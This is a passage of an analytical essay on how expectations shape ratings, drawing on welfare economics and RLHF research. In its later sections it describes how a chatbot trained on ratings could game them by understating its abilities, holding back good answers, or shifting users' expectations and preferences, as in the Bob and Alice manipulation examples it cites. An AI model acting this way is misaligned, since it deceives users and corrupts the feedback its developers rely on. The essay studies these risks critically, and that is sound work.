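Researchers could combine these ideas in one experiment by giving several hundred people the same result, such as a chatbot's answer that deserves about a 6. Beforehand, they would randomly lead a third of the people to expect about an 8 and a third to expect about a 4, and say nothing to the rest. They could do this without lying by showing a selection of the chatbot's better or worse real answers, though they should explain the selection afterwards. Small bets on the judges' score would show whether the examples had changed people's expectations.

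Random assignment avoids the weakness of the exam-grade study, in which students had formed their own expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin similarly advise happiness researchers to compare everybody in one situation with everybody in another, not people who made different choices in the same situation. In one study they cite, for example, people likely to smoke were happier where tobacco taxes were higher, whether or not they actually smoked.

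Everybody would then rate, in random order and on a scale from 0 to 100, how good the answer would be for somebody who had expected nothing and how they feel about getting it. They would also rate a few unrelated answers, to check whether seeing excellent examples had changed how they used the scale. This check borrows from a study that Benjamin and colleagues describe, in which patients rated life with their own disease higher than healthy people did, but the two groups agreed about other diseases, so their disagreement was probably about the disease and not the scale.

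Judges unaware of the groups would score the same answer and count its factual errors. If the groups disagree about quality, at least one of them is wrong, and the judges can help show which.

Finally, people would choose between another answer from the same source and a substitute that the judges had scored 5.5. A week later, they would look at both answers again, without any introduction, and choose again. Researchers would also ask them how much quality they would have given up to start with modest expectations. That question has to be hypothetical, because nobody can expect a 4 from something they know is a 6.

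| | Real loss | Distortion | Learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality scores | The same in every group and close to the judges' | Lower or higher after high hopes, and further from the judges' | The same in every group and close to the judges' |
| Feelings | Worse after high hopes, even when people agree about quality | Worse only when people also underrate the answer | Worse the more people revise their expectations |
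| Choice at once, then a week later | Same source both times | Substitute at first, then the same source | Same source both times |
| What people would give up for modest hopes, looking back | Something | Nothing | Only what a better forecast would have been worth to them |

The predictions in the distortion column rest on the contrast effect, in which disappointment lowers judged quality. If people instead pull their ratings towards their expectations, the group with high hopes should overrate the answer and stay with the source at first. With about 250 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference on a ten-point scale, if ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points.

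Real people would probably show a mixture of felt loss and misjudgement. Suppose people with high hopes rate the answer's quality 5 and people with low hopes rate it 6, while their feelings differ by three points. The difference in judged quality presumably explains part of the gap in feelings. To estimate how much, researchers would have to compare people who gave the same quality score. But hopes are no longer randomly assigned among those people, so the estimate would be less reliable than the overall gap.

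Such a test could separate a bad feeling from a bad judgement well. It would be less useful for distinguishing a real loss from a learning signal, because on both views people would feel let down while judging the answer correctly. Researchers could tell half the participants that they will never use the source again, which would leave that half little to learn. If those participants were much less disappointed than the rest, that would support the learning-signal view. Whether the feeling counts as a loss would still depend on a normative assumption, for example that it counts if people would give something up to avoid it after they have calmed down.

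### Changing the question

The test also depends on people keeping the two questions apart. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied whether researchers can change the standard people use when comparing examples to train a model. Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. They had all learned the same scoring rules: lose 1 point for each move, gain 1 for each coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal.

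People can compare routes by partial return, the points collected so far, or by regret, how far a route falls short of the best possible play. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. One vehicle moves three squares towards it and scores −3. Another moves three squares away, collects three coins, and scores 0. The second vehicle is ahead on points, but it is now 13 moves from the goal and can finish with at most 37 points, while the first can finish with 40. The first vehicle's route therefore has less regret.

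Showing people the partial return or the regret of each route moved their preferences towards that standard, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people to work out either measure themselves also did this. But when people learned a standard in one game and then judged routes in another, only those who had learned partial return kept using it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret was too tiring to apply in an unfamiliar game.

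They also tried changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to a version that encouraged people to judge by one standard. Answers moved in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some standards in some settings. Everybody had learned the same scoring rules, so people who value the same things can give different answers depending on how researchers ask. Asking Ana separately about quality may help, but the wording alone may not keep her disappointment out of the answer.

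Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people change their answers when they think a system will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. So Ana might give a 3 to a result she considers a 6, to make the chatbot try harder.

Training people to ignore their expectations might give a developer ratings that better reflect quality, but it would prevent the proposed test from measuring how much expectations affect people without that training.

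## Does lowering expectations make people better off?

If disappointment is a real loss, lowering people's expectations looks like an easy way to help them. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, lowering Ana's expectations would make her much happier with the same 6. If disappointment only distorts her judgement, it is less clear that lower expectations would help her. But in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, the first formal welfare analysis of the subject, Reck and Seibold (2026) found that people who disagree about whether disappointment counts as a real loss can often agree about whether to raise or lower a reference point.

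### A weight for disappointment

In their model, a person divides her income z between a good x, which costs p per unit, and everything else, y. She also has a reference point r for the amount of x. She chooses as if she were maximising u(x) + y + v(x, r), where u(x) + y is her consumption utility and v is her gain–loss utility. Her welfare is

w = u(x) + y + πv(x, r).

The normative weight π is the share of gain–loss utility that counts toward welfare. It is 1 if disappointment is a real loss and 0 if it is a bias. Reck and Seibold consider only these two values, but the formula also allows values in between. At those values, welfare is a weighted average of welfare at π = 0 and welfare at π = 1, so a change that raises both also raises welfare at every π in between.

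To find the effect of a small change in r, we can replace y by z − px and differentiate, allowing for the fact that her choice of x may change too:

dw/dr = (u′(x) − p + π · ∂v/∂x) · dx/dr + π · ∂v/∂r.

She has already chosen the x that suits her best, gains and losses included, so u′(x) + ∂v/∂x = p. Substituting this gives

dw/dr = −(1 − π) · ∂v/∂x · dx/dr + π · ∂v/∂r.

The last term is the direct effect of comparing the same amount of x with a different reference point, which matters only if gain–loss utility counts. The other term is the behavioural effect. If π = 1, small changes in her choice make no difference to her welfare, because she was already doing the best she could. If π = 0, she has been buying the wrong amount in order to avoid a loss that doesn't count, so she benefits if the new reference point brings her closer to the right amount.

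Suppose Ana is booking a holiday. Once she has booked x days, a further day is worth 10 − x to her, and each day costs 4. Without any expectations, she would book 6 days. But she expected 8, and each day short of that hurts by 1. She books 7, because the seventh day is worth about 3.5 in itself and spares her a loss of 1. Economists often use this version of the model, in which falling short of expectations hurts but exceeding them brings no extra pleasure. Reck and Seibold call it simple loss aversion. The table leaves out Ana's income, which is the same throughout.

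| Days she expected | Days she books | Welfare if π = 0 | Welfare if π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

Lowering her expectation never harms her in either column. If π = 1, she gains mostly because her losses shrink. If π = 0, she gains only when her expectation drops from 7 to 6, because she then stops booking a day that isn't worth its price. How much she gains depends heavily on π. Lowering her expectation from 10 to 8 is worth two points if π = 1 and nothing if π = 0.

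In the table, lowering Ana's expectation below 6 days also brings no further gain, because this version gives no value to pleasant surprises. If surpluses do bring pleasure and π = 1, her welfare keeps rising as her expectation falls, so the best reference point is the lowest one possible. Reck and Seibold prove in their supplemental appendix that no choices between x and y could distinguish the two versions. Economists can therefore learn from her holiday bookings how much extra she dislikes falling short, but not whether a pleasant surprise would make her better off.

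### When lower is not better

Ana may also have expectations about money, so that if she expects to take only 4 days, she expects to keep what the other days would have cost. Suppose that spending the price of one day more than she expected hurts by 1, as much as missing an expected day does. She now books 5 days instead of 6, because the sixth is worth about 4.5, which is less than its price of 4 plus the 1 she would lose through regret at spending the money. Her welfare is 17.5 if π = 0 and 16.5 if π = 1, the same as when she expected 8 days. The best expectation is 6 days, which is what she would choose if she had no expectations.

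Reck and Seibold call gain–loss utility like this "single-peaked", because it is highest when she gets exactly what she expected. They show that, in general, welfare in such cases rises as the reference point approaches her ideal amount, from either side and for either value of π. If her expectations about days and money could be lowered separately, low expectations would usually still be best. Often they can't be lowered separately, because people who expect less of one thing tend to expect more of another.

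Two further cases are more unusual. In the first, people don't mind losses but undervalue anything above the reference point. Reck and Seibold point out in a 2023 working paper that such people would make the same choices as loss-averse people, yet would be better off with a higher reference point. Reck and Seibold set this possibility aside because brain studies suggest that people do react to losses. In the second case, each further point of shortfall hurts less than the one before. An impossibly high expectation is then harmless if π = 0, because someone too far from her target to reach it stops chasing it and chooses sensibly. If π = 1, the same expectation is the worst she could have.

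### Retiring at the normal age

Reck and Seibold applied their model to German workers born in 1946, whose normal retirement age was 65. These workers were about thirty times as likely to retire in the month they reached that age as the pattern in surrounding months would predict. Financial incentives can't explain this, since the pension rules rewarded work after 65 more than work before it. Retirements also dropped sharply after 65, which suggests that most people who stopped at the normal age would otherwise have worked longer. They seem to have regarded each month of work after 65 as a loss of leisure.

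Raising the normal retirement age to 66 lowers the reference point, because workers come to expect less leisure. In the simulations, this change made people retire four and a half months later on average. In practice, a higher normal age usually comes with a pension cut, because workers have to wait longer for a full pension, so the simulations cover the change with and without a cut. The table shows the effects in euros per worker, valued at age 65.

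| | Pension rules unchanged | Linked pension cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pension system's finances | +6,358 | +10,017 |
| Workers, π = 0 | +1,280 | −2,379 |
| Workers, π = 1 | +2,391 | −1,268 |
| Total, π = 0 | +7,638 | +7,638 |
| Total, π = 1 | +8,749 | +8,749 |

If π = 0 and the pension rules stay the same, workers gain because their extra €4,230 of consumption is worth more to them than the €2,950 cost of the extra work. If π = 1, they also lose €6,835 from working past the normal age but gain €7,946 from having a less demanding standard of leisure. Society gains overall for both values of π, but most of the gain goes to the pension system. The linked cut leaves the average worker worse off, although society's total gain is the same.

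Paying people to retire later is harder to evaluate. Reck and Seibold simulated raising the bonus for working past the normal retirement age from 6% to about 10.4% a year, which delays retirement by the same four and a half months. The total effect is a gain of €8,219 per worker if π = 0 and a loss of €523 if π = 1. Someone unsure about π therefore has better reason to change the normal age than the bonus.

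The case for raising the normal age is weaker if workers also have expectations about their income. Reck and Seibold estimate that about 13% of the people who stopped at 65 would otherwise have retired earlier but stayed on to reach the income they expected. With this included, the total gain from the reform is €7,630 if π = 0 and €2,713 if π = 1. Both values still support raising the age, but the best normal age is above 68 if π = 0 and slightly below 66 if π = 1. The 13% is uncertain because it depends on guessing when people would have retired without a normal age. If the true share were above 18%, someone who sets π to 1 should reject even the one-year rise.

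A simple model of loss aversion implies that the government should raise the normal retirement age as far as it can. Reck and Seibold doubt that this would work, because people would probably not accept 80 as a normal age to retire. In the published paper, they claim benefits only for "local increases".

### A result that has already arrived

In the German case, the government can set the normal retirement age by law, so the age it announces is the official one. The model likewise assumes that an outsider can set the reference point without saying anything false. But in Ana's original case, her expectation is a belief about how good a result will be. If it is too high, the truth will lower it to 6, but only a falsehood will lower it to 4. Believing that falsehood may lead her to make worse choices. For example, if she could get a sure 5 elsewhere, she would take it and lose a point of consumption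 utility.

The model also leaves out risk. Everyone in it knows exactly what they will get for their money, but most people who hope for a good result are unsure they will get it. Reck and Seibold's 2025 slides list welfare under uncertainty as an open question.

The most important difference is timing. If π = 0, lower expectations help only by improving people's choices. When Ana rates a result she already has, there is no choice left to improve, so dx/dr is zero and only the direct effect, π · ∂v/∂r, remains. With η = 1 and λ = 2, lowering her expectation from 8 to 4 raises her gain–loss utility from −4 to +2, so her welfare rises by 6π. That is 6 points for someone who regards disappointment as a full loss (π = 1) and 0 for someone who regards it as a bias (π = 0). The two sides agree about retirement because workers still have a decision to make, but they have to argue about π when a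 rating is given after the event.

Lower expectations wouldn't be an unqualified good even if π were high, as Sen's point about people who have learned to be content with very little shows. They also have drawbacks that Reck and Seibold's model doesn't include.

### Bad news about the future

Someone who learns that she should expect less has just had bad news. Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, added this to their theory. In each period, a person's utility is

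m(c) + Σ γ · N(new beliefs | old beliefs).

N is the gain–loss utility from a change in her beliefs about what she will get, and the sum covers the present period and every later one. The weight γ is 1 for the present and at most 1 for the future, and it never rises as the outcome gets further away. Their earlier models in effect set γ to zero for the future, so people there could lower their expectations without feeling any loss from doing so.

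Suppose Ana expects an 8 and will get a 6 on Friday. If nobody warns her, she has a loss of λ · 2 = 4 on Friday. If someone tells her the truth on Monday, she has a loss of γλ · 2 = 4γ on Monday and none on Friday. If someone falsely tells her on Monday to expect a 4, she has a loss of 8γ that day and a gain of 2 on Friday. The table gives the totals.

| What Ana hears on Monday | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 1 |
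|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| The truth (a 6) | 0 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| A false warning (a 4) | +2 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

Telling her the truth is never worse for her than saying nothing. The false warning is better than the truth only if γ is below one half. More generally, each extra point of false pessimism takes away γλ on Monday and adds 1 on Friday, so it helps only if γ is less than 1/λ. This calculation uses Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, but they don't consider false warnings because they assume that people's beliefs are correct.

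They think a γ between 0 and 1 is most plausible but admit that there is hardly any evidence on how it changes with time. They cite a study by Hsee and Tsai that found that news about something a person will soon consume can affect her more than consuming it. If that is typical, γ is not small for results that are only days away, and false pessimism does more harm than good.

A last-minute warning does little for Ana, as explained earlier, but an early one is better if γ is lower for distant events. Vague warnings, however, can do harm. Suppose she faces an even chance of an 8 or a 4. If she waits for the result, she loses 1 point of gain–loss utility on average. If she hears it early, she loses γ instead. With a hint that is right three times in four, she loses 0.75 + 0.5γ, which is worse than no hint if γ is above one half. The hint may raise her hopes before the result dashes them, and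 loss aversion makes such reversals hurt on balance.

Experiments on betting support this indirectly. Gneezy and Potters gave people money to bet on a lottery with a two-in-three chance of losing. Those who saw the result of every round bet less than those who saw only the total for three rounds. The people who saw more results could also change their bets more often, but Bellemare and colleagues later separated the two factors and found that the frequent results were mostly responsible.

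### Looking forward to things

People also enjoy expecting good things. Gollier and Muermann (2006), in *Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment*, use the example of a runner training for a marathon. An optimistic runner has three months of pleasant anticipation but may be disappointed on the day, while a pessimistic one has three gloomy months but may be pleasantly surprised. They point out that if only disappointment mattered, as in Bell's model, everybody would want to be as pessimistic as possible.

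In their model, people choose what to expect by weighing savouring against disappointment. Suppose that Ana will certainly get a 6 but could bring herself to expect anything from 4 to 8. Suppose also that each point she expects takes half a point off how good the result will feel, and that utility is logarithmic, so equal percentage improvements are worth the same. If e is what she expects and k is the weight of savouring relative to the result itself, she chooses e to maximise

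k · ln(e/2) + ln(6 − e/2).

The solution is e = 12k/(1 + k). Ana should expect a 4 if savouring counts half as much as the result, a 6 if they count equally, and an 8 if savouring counts twice as much. On these numbers, the expectation that led to her disappointment could have been the best one for her. Gollier and Muermann argue that k is larger when people wait longer, so low expectations suit a result that comes in a minute better than one that comes in a year. The happiness equation from the gambling experiments has a similar implication, since people who expected more were happier until they learned the outcome.

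Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) go further in favour of optimism. In *Optimal Expectations*, they suppose that people's beliefs maximise their average happiness over time, including the happiness of looking forward. Optimism makes people's decisions worse, but a little optimism does almost no harm, because choices close to the best one are almost as good. In the holiday example, booking one day too many loses half a point, while booking a tenth of a day too many would lose only 0.005. The pleasure of anticipation, by contrast, grows in proportion to the optimism. They conclude that people should generally be a little too hopeful.

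Their model recommends optimism partly because it leaves out disappointment, while Bell's recommends pessimism because it leaves out anticipation. Gollier and Muermann object that people are not always optimistic, and mention the many households that own no shares. None of these papers measured how much people enjoy anticipation, so they show that lowering expectations can in principle reduce that enjoyment, but not by how much. The loss is plausibly close to zero for a chatbot's answer that arrives in seconds.

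### Low expectations that come true

The calculations so far assume that Ana's result is a 6 whatever she expects, but low expectations can make an experience worse. In *Try It, You'll Like It*, Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) offered drinkers a beer with a little balsamic vinegar added. People who learned about the vinegar before tasting liked the beer much less than people who were not told, while people who learned about it just after tasting liked it nearly as much as those who were not told. If the information had affected only their opinion of vinegar in beer, it should have mattered equally in both cases, so hearing it first probably changed the taste itself. Similarly, someone warned that an answer will be mediocre could read it less carefully and get less from it.

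Low expectations can also reduce effort. Participants in the Greek text experiment were willing to do more work when the $20 was likely, so lowering their hopes to spare them disappointment would also have reduced the work they did. Whether that is bad for them depends on π. If π = 0, they were doing too much tedious work to avoid a loss that doesn't matter, and lower hopes would have helped.

Low expectations can make people worse off when they lead people to undervalue effort. A student who expects to fail may not study, and the poor result that follows seems to justify the expectation. The slightly pessimistic agent described earlier, which never left the place it knew, had a similar problem.

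### Bracing for disappointment

People sometimes lower their own expectations to protect themselves, which psychologists call bracing. In *Blessed Are Those Who Expect Nothing* (van Dijk, Zeelenberg and van der Pligt, 2003), people estimated how well they had done on a test. They gave lower estimates when the test measured something that mattered to them and they expected to learn their score soon. We would expect this if they were trying to avoid disappointment, because a test that doesn't matter to them is unlikely to disappoint them, and people who get their score later can wait to lower their expectations.

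James Shepperd and colleagues had found a similar change over time in 1996. Students were too optimistic about an exam a month beforehand, fairly accurate once they had taken it, and too pessimistic seconds before they got their marks. Taking the exam told them something about how they had done, which can explain why they became more accurate, but not why they then became too pessimistic, because they learned nothing new while they waited.

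In *The Costs of Optimism and the Benefits of Pessimism*, Sweeny and Shepperd (2010) asked students to predict an exam mark and to report their emotions before and after learning it. Students who had predicted too high a mark felt worse afterwards than the others. But the predictions weren't randomly assigned, so students who overestimated their marks may have differed in other ways, including how much they needed a good mark.

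The students' estimates may also not have matched what they expected. A student who says 60 just before the marks come out may still privately hope for 75 and name a low figure to avoid embarrassment. If so, her real reference point hasn't moved, and a 65 will disappoint her as much as if she had said nothing. Kőszegi and Rabin's models also suggest that bracing only seconds before the result is too late to help. But if bracing does work that late, waiting until the last moment is a good strategy, because the student can enjoy a month of hoping for a good mark and then have only a few seconds of gloom.

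## Should a preference learner respect, correct or lower expectations?

A system that learns from ratings may come to lower people's expectations, because a rating depends partly on what the rater expected. Students also lower their own expectations when they brace for a bad mark.

### Ratings as training data

How much this matters depends on what developers do with ratings. At Meta, Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal partly because people who give them tend to come back. New users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

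They then compared versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. A weight of 0.1 on hearts raised them by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by about 4%. A weight of 0.3 produced the 28% rise mentioned earlier and lowered helpfulness by about 16%. People often tap the heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original and tended to end conversations.

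Meta's chatbot could learn to promise less under this set-up, though nobody at Meta reported that it had. The reward model's input includes up to ten earlier turns as well as the reply. If the chatbot warns that it can offer only a rough sketch and then produces something good, the reward model can learn that this sequence gets hearts. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, so its scores would be slow to reflect a decline in the answers themselves. Han and colleagues propose using the scores, together with other checks, to block the release of new versions that would get fewer hearts. Across ten earlier versions, the scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

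Search companies are also learning to predict satisfaction. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. They collected 6,589 searches in which a pop-up had asked the user to rate the summary from 1 to 5, then trained a language model to predict the rating from the query, the summary and what the user did next, such as opening a link or rewording the query. A user who spends a minute on a linked page may have found the summary inadequate or been made curious by it, so the model interprets each action before it predicts a score.

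The predictor's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings. Automated checks of whether a summary was faithful to its sources had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.08 with those ratings, so satisfied users had not necessarily received accurate summaries. Expectations may partly explain why ratings tracked faithfulness so weakly, but it is at least as likely that people seldom check the sources. The ratings were used to train only the predictor, but if a company then used the predictor to improve the system that writes the summaries, any effect of expectations on the ratings would also influence the summaries.

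### Two promises

Suppose a chatbot handling a request can either promise an 8 and deliver a 6 (option A) or promise a 3 and deliver a 5 (option B). The user believes the promise, and her rating follows gain–loss utility with η = 1 and λ = 2.

| | Promise | Result | Gain–loss utility | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 5 | +2 | 7 |

A learner that maximises ratings will choose B, even though B's result is worse. It will also learn to raise ratings by promising less, without doing more work. When the result q is at least as good as the promise p, the rating is 2q − p, so promising one point less adds a point to the rating. A chatbot that promised a 0 and delivered a 4 would get an 8, the same rating as one that promised an 8 and delivered it.

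Experience limits this, because people who use the chatbot often will learn what it can do. Suppose a regular user's expectation is a weighted average of the promise and the usual result, with weight w on the promise. Option A then gets 6 − 4w and option B gets 5 + 2w. When w is one half, B still gets the higher rating, 6 to 4. A, the better result, gets the higher rating only when w is below one sixth, which means the user almost entirely ignores promises. New users know only the promise, so they will keep rewarding modest ones.

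Holding back good answers so that later ones look like improvements can raise a user's last rating while lowering her total. Suppose that she starts out expecting a 3, afterwards expects whatever she got last time, and rates each answer by its quality plus the amount by which it beats her expectation. If the chatbot gives her a 6 four times, her ratings are 9, 6, 6 and 6, a total of 27. If it gives her a 3, 4, 5 and 6, her ratings are 3, 5, 6 and 7, a total of 21. Her surprises add up to three points in both cases, because her expectation rises from 3 to 6 either way, so the totals differ only because the slow climb gives her worse answers. But a learner trained only on the last rating would favor the climb, which ends with a 7 instead of a 6.

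Asking people to compare two answers gives some protection against the effect of expectations, because the same expectation applies to both. The protection weakens if each answer comes with its own promise.

### What people expect of AI

The two-promise case assumes that a modest promise raises ratings. In 2019 Rafal Kocielnik, Saleema Amershi and Paul Bennett tested ways of preparing people for an imperfect AI assistant, which spotted meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time. People had very different opinions of a version that avoided false alarms and one that avoided missed requests, although both were equally accurate. Methods of setting expectations beforehand, such as showing people how accurate the assistant was, made them significantly more willing to accept it. All of these methods gave accurate information, so the experiment supports honest warnings but doesn't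 test false modesty.

Designers can describe a chatbot as something like a toddler or an experienced butler. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues varied this description for 260 people. The "chatbot" was a human operator who did not know which description the user had seen. People rated it better after descriptions that suggested low competence, and in a second study they were less willing to adopt it when the description suggested more competence. Gain–loss utility predicts this pattern.

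Morabito and colleagues got a different result with language models. People ended up with higher opinions of the models that a web page had oversold. One possible reason is that a human operator in 2020 did better than people expected of a chatbot, which pleased them. The oversold models didn't exceed expectations, and assimilation may have mattered more.

A simple calculation shows why the direction could vary. Suppose each extra point of expectation raises the rating by a points, in addition to its effect on gain–loss utility. Raising the promise by a point then changes the rating by a − 1 while the promise is below the result, and by a − 2 once it is above. If a is below 1, the learner gets the best rating by promising as little as it can. If a is above 2, it does so by promising as much as it can. Between 1 and 2, an accurate promise gets the best rating, but only because a happens to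 fall in that range. A developer therefore can't assume that training on ratings will make a chatbot underpromise. It could as easily make it overpromise, and the balance may differ between kinds of user.

Promises also affect who tries a system. In a third study, Khadpe and colleagues found that descriptions suggesting greater competence made people more eager to try one. Suppose that 100 people each have an alternative worth 4. If only 20 of them try a chatbot described as a 3, and it turns out to be a 5, those 20 rate it 7. The other 80 each get one point less quality than they could have, and they leave no ratings.

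### Respecting the rating

A learner that respects reference points treats the rating as a measure of how well the person did. The advantages are that it doesn't have to guess what anybody expected and doesn't overrule people about their own experience. If disappointment is a full loss of welfare, the user with option B is better off, at least for that one answer. Option B can still be better if only part of gain–loss utility counts. If gain–loss utility has normative weight π, option A is worth 6 − 4π and option B is worth 5 + 2π, so B is better whenever π is above one sixth.

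Respecting a person's expectation becomes a problem when the learner can change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of problem. The usual mathematical model of a learning system scores every action with one fixed reward function. In the paper, the reward function depends on θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes her beliefs and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Ana's expectations are therefore part of θ.

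In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he scores this at −100, but after the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories three times totals −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, while leaving him alone totals 0. The system therefore does best by converting him, although he would have objected at the start. They point out that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time use a similar objective.

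They compare eight objectives, which differ in the cognitive state used to score each outcome. Suppose Ana arrives expecting an 8, and the chatbot can deliver a 6 or a 5 and can influence what she expects. The table applies the objectives to this case.

| Objective | Expectation used to score the result | What the chatbot learns |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | What Ana expects when she gets the result | To promise less |
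| Final | What she expects at the end | To promise less, and to play down the standard even after delivering |
| Initial | The 8 she arrived with | To deliver the 6, since it scores 2 and the 5 scores −1 |
| Natural shifts | What she would have come to expect without the chatbot | To deliver the 6 |
| Constrained real-time | What she expects, with any influence on it forbidden | To do almost nothing, since nearly every answer affects what she expects next |
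| Myopic | What she expects at the next rating only | To promise less, if the promise and the result belong to the same step |
| Privileged | One expectation that the developer considers correct | To deliver the 6 |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every expectation she could have, all of which must approve | To deliver the 6 |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives have flaws. Scoring by the initial state can keep a person stuck with preferences she would have outgrown. The chatbot would keep treating Ana as someone who expects an 8 long after she had learned better. The natural-shifts objective is awkward here because, without the chatbot, she might have no expectations about it at all. Unambiguous desirability often allows only inaction.

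But the choice between a 6 and a 5 is easier than Bob's case. Bob's preferences about conspiracy theories differ between his two states, so the right answer depends on which state has authority. For Ana, the 6 is better under any fixed expectation. If she expects an 8, the 6 scores 2 and the 5 scores −1. If she expects a 3, they score 9 and 7. Real-time scoring goes wrong only because it scores the 6 against one expectation and the 5 against another. Carroll and colleagues note that this objective can miss the right answer even when that answer is the same under every state's preferences. So a developer who wants to respect Ana's reference point can still avoid rewarding option B by scoring both results against the same expectation.

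Planning over a longer period would help only partly. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that offers clickbait because it gains clicks today, but loses them later when users stop trusting it. A system that plans further ahead can take that later loss into account. It could also notice that people leave after hearing that they should expect a 3. But it would also have time to influence people slowly, for example by convincing them that nobody's answers are much good.

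### Correcting for expectations

A learner that corrects for reference points estimates what each person expected and removes the effect of that expectation from their rating. If the model is right and the learner knows η, λ and the expectation e, it can recover the result exactly from a rating y. The result is (y + 2e)/3 for a disappointed user and (y + e)/2 for a pleasantly surprised one. Option A's rating of 2 becomes (2 + 16)/3 = 6 and option B's rating of 7 becomes (7 + 3)/2 = 5, so the learner now prefers A.

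In practice, the learner won't know a user's expectation, e. A low rating alone cannot show whether the result was poor or the user's hopes were high, so the learner needs other information, such as the user's answer to a question asked beforehand. If it guesses, its errors will affect users. The table shows what happens when the learner assumes that everybody expects a 6.

| Person | Expected | Result | Rating | Learner's estimate of the result |
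|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Dina | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Dina suffers most, because she has the worst result by far but the learner estimates that she got a better one than Ana. A developer who used these estimates to decide whose answers most needed improving would choose Ana's. In general, a learner that assumes an average expectation overestimates the results of people who expect little, and they are likely to include people whom other services have already treated badly.

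A learner can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose Eve expected a 2, got a 2 and rates it 2. If the learner takes her for a demanding user who expected an 8, it records a 6 and treats a justified complaint as fussiness. This mistake is most likely with people who complain a lot, some of whom complain because they keep getting bad answers. Differences in loss aversion cause errors too. If Ana were gain-seeking, with λ = 0.5, she would rate her 6 as a 5, and a learner that assumed λ = 2 would conclude that she got a 7.

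Correction also changes the learner's incentive to influence people, but may not remove it. Suppose that the chatbot gives an answer worth 5 and lowers the user's expectation from 5 to 3 by using a hesitant tone, which the learner's estimate of her expectation only half captures. The learner assumes that she expected a 4 and corrects her rating of 7 to (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5, so the same answer scores half a point more. Training would then favour ways of lowering expectations that the estimate misses, which would also be harder for the developer to notice.

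There is also an objection of principle to both extremes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to the passage, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when it matters most, and one that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. Respecting every rating comes close to the first mistake, and correcting every rating can come close to the second.

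The objection is strongest when the correction changes what the person gets. If Ana asks for a longer answer and the system decides that her request only reflects inflated hopes, it has overruled her. Using a corrected rating to find out which of two answers was better is much less intrusive, just as a teacher can adjust for a strict examiner without overruling any student. A developer can also keep the raw rating beside the corrected one, so that a person's reported unhappiness stays in the data.

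### Is understating deception?

The system could also lower expectations on purpose. A true warning, such as telling Ana that her answer will probably be a 6, raises few objections, even if she would have enjoyed a few more minutes of hoping for an 8. The hard case is a system that can deliver a 5 but leads people to expect a 3.

On a common definition, deceiving someone means intentionally making her believe something you know is false. A company that told its chatbot to understate its abilities would meet this definition. Training on ratings can produce the same behaviour without anybody intending it, and it is unclear whether the chatbot itself intends anything. But once the company notices the pattern and decides to keep it, the company is responsible for the false impression.

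Even if understatement is ordinary good manners, it raises ratings only to the extent that it gives people a false belief. A restaurant may quote forty minutes for a table that will be ready in twenty-five, and few people feel cheated. But if everybody knows that restaurants do this, nobody believes the quote or is pleasantly surprised by the shorter wait. If people do believe it, some will go to another restaurant. The restaurant's best defence is that the forty minutes is a commitment rather than a forecast. A chatbot can openly commit to a minimum by saying that its answer will be worth at least a 3 and probably a 5.

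Carroll and colleagues give an example close to lowering someone's expectations. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet, although she would have been horrified at the start. Her satisfaction is a poor defence of the assistant, because the assistant produced the standard she now judges by. The same applies to Ana if a chatbot has taught her to be content with a 5 when she could have had a 6.

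The companies' published rules give reasons not to understate, though they were mostly written with other problems in mind. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that its models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A chatbot that says it can manage only a rough answer when it expects to do better breaks this rule. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and people choose badly when a forecast misleads them.

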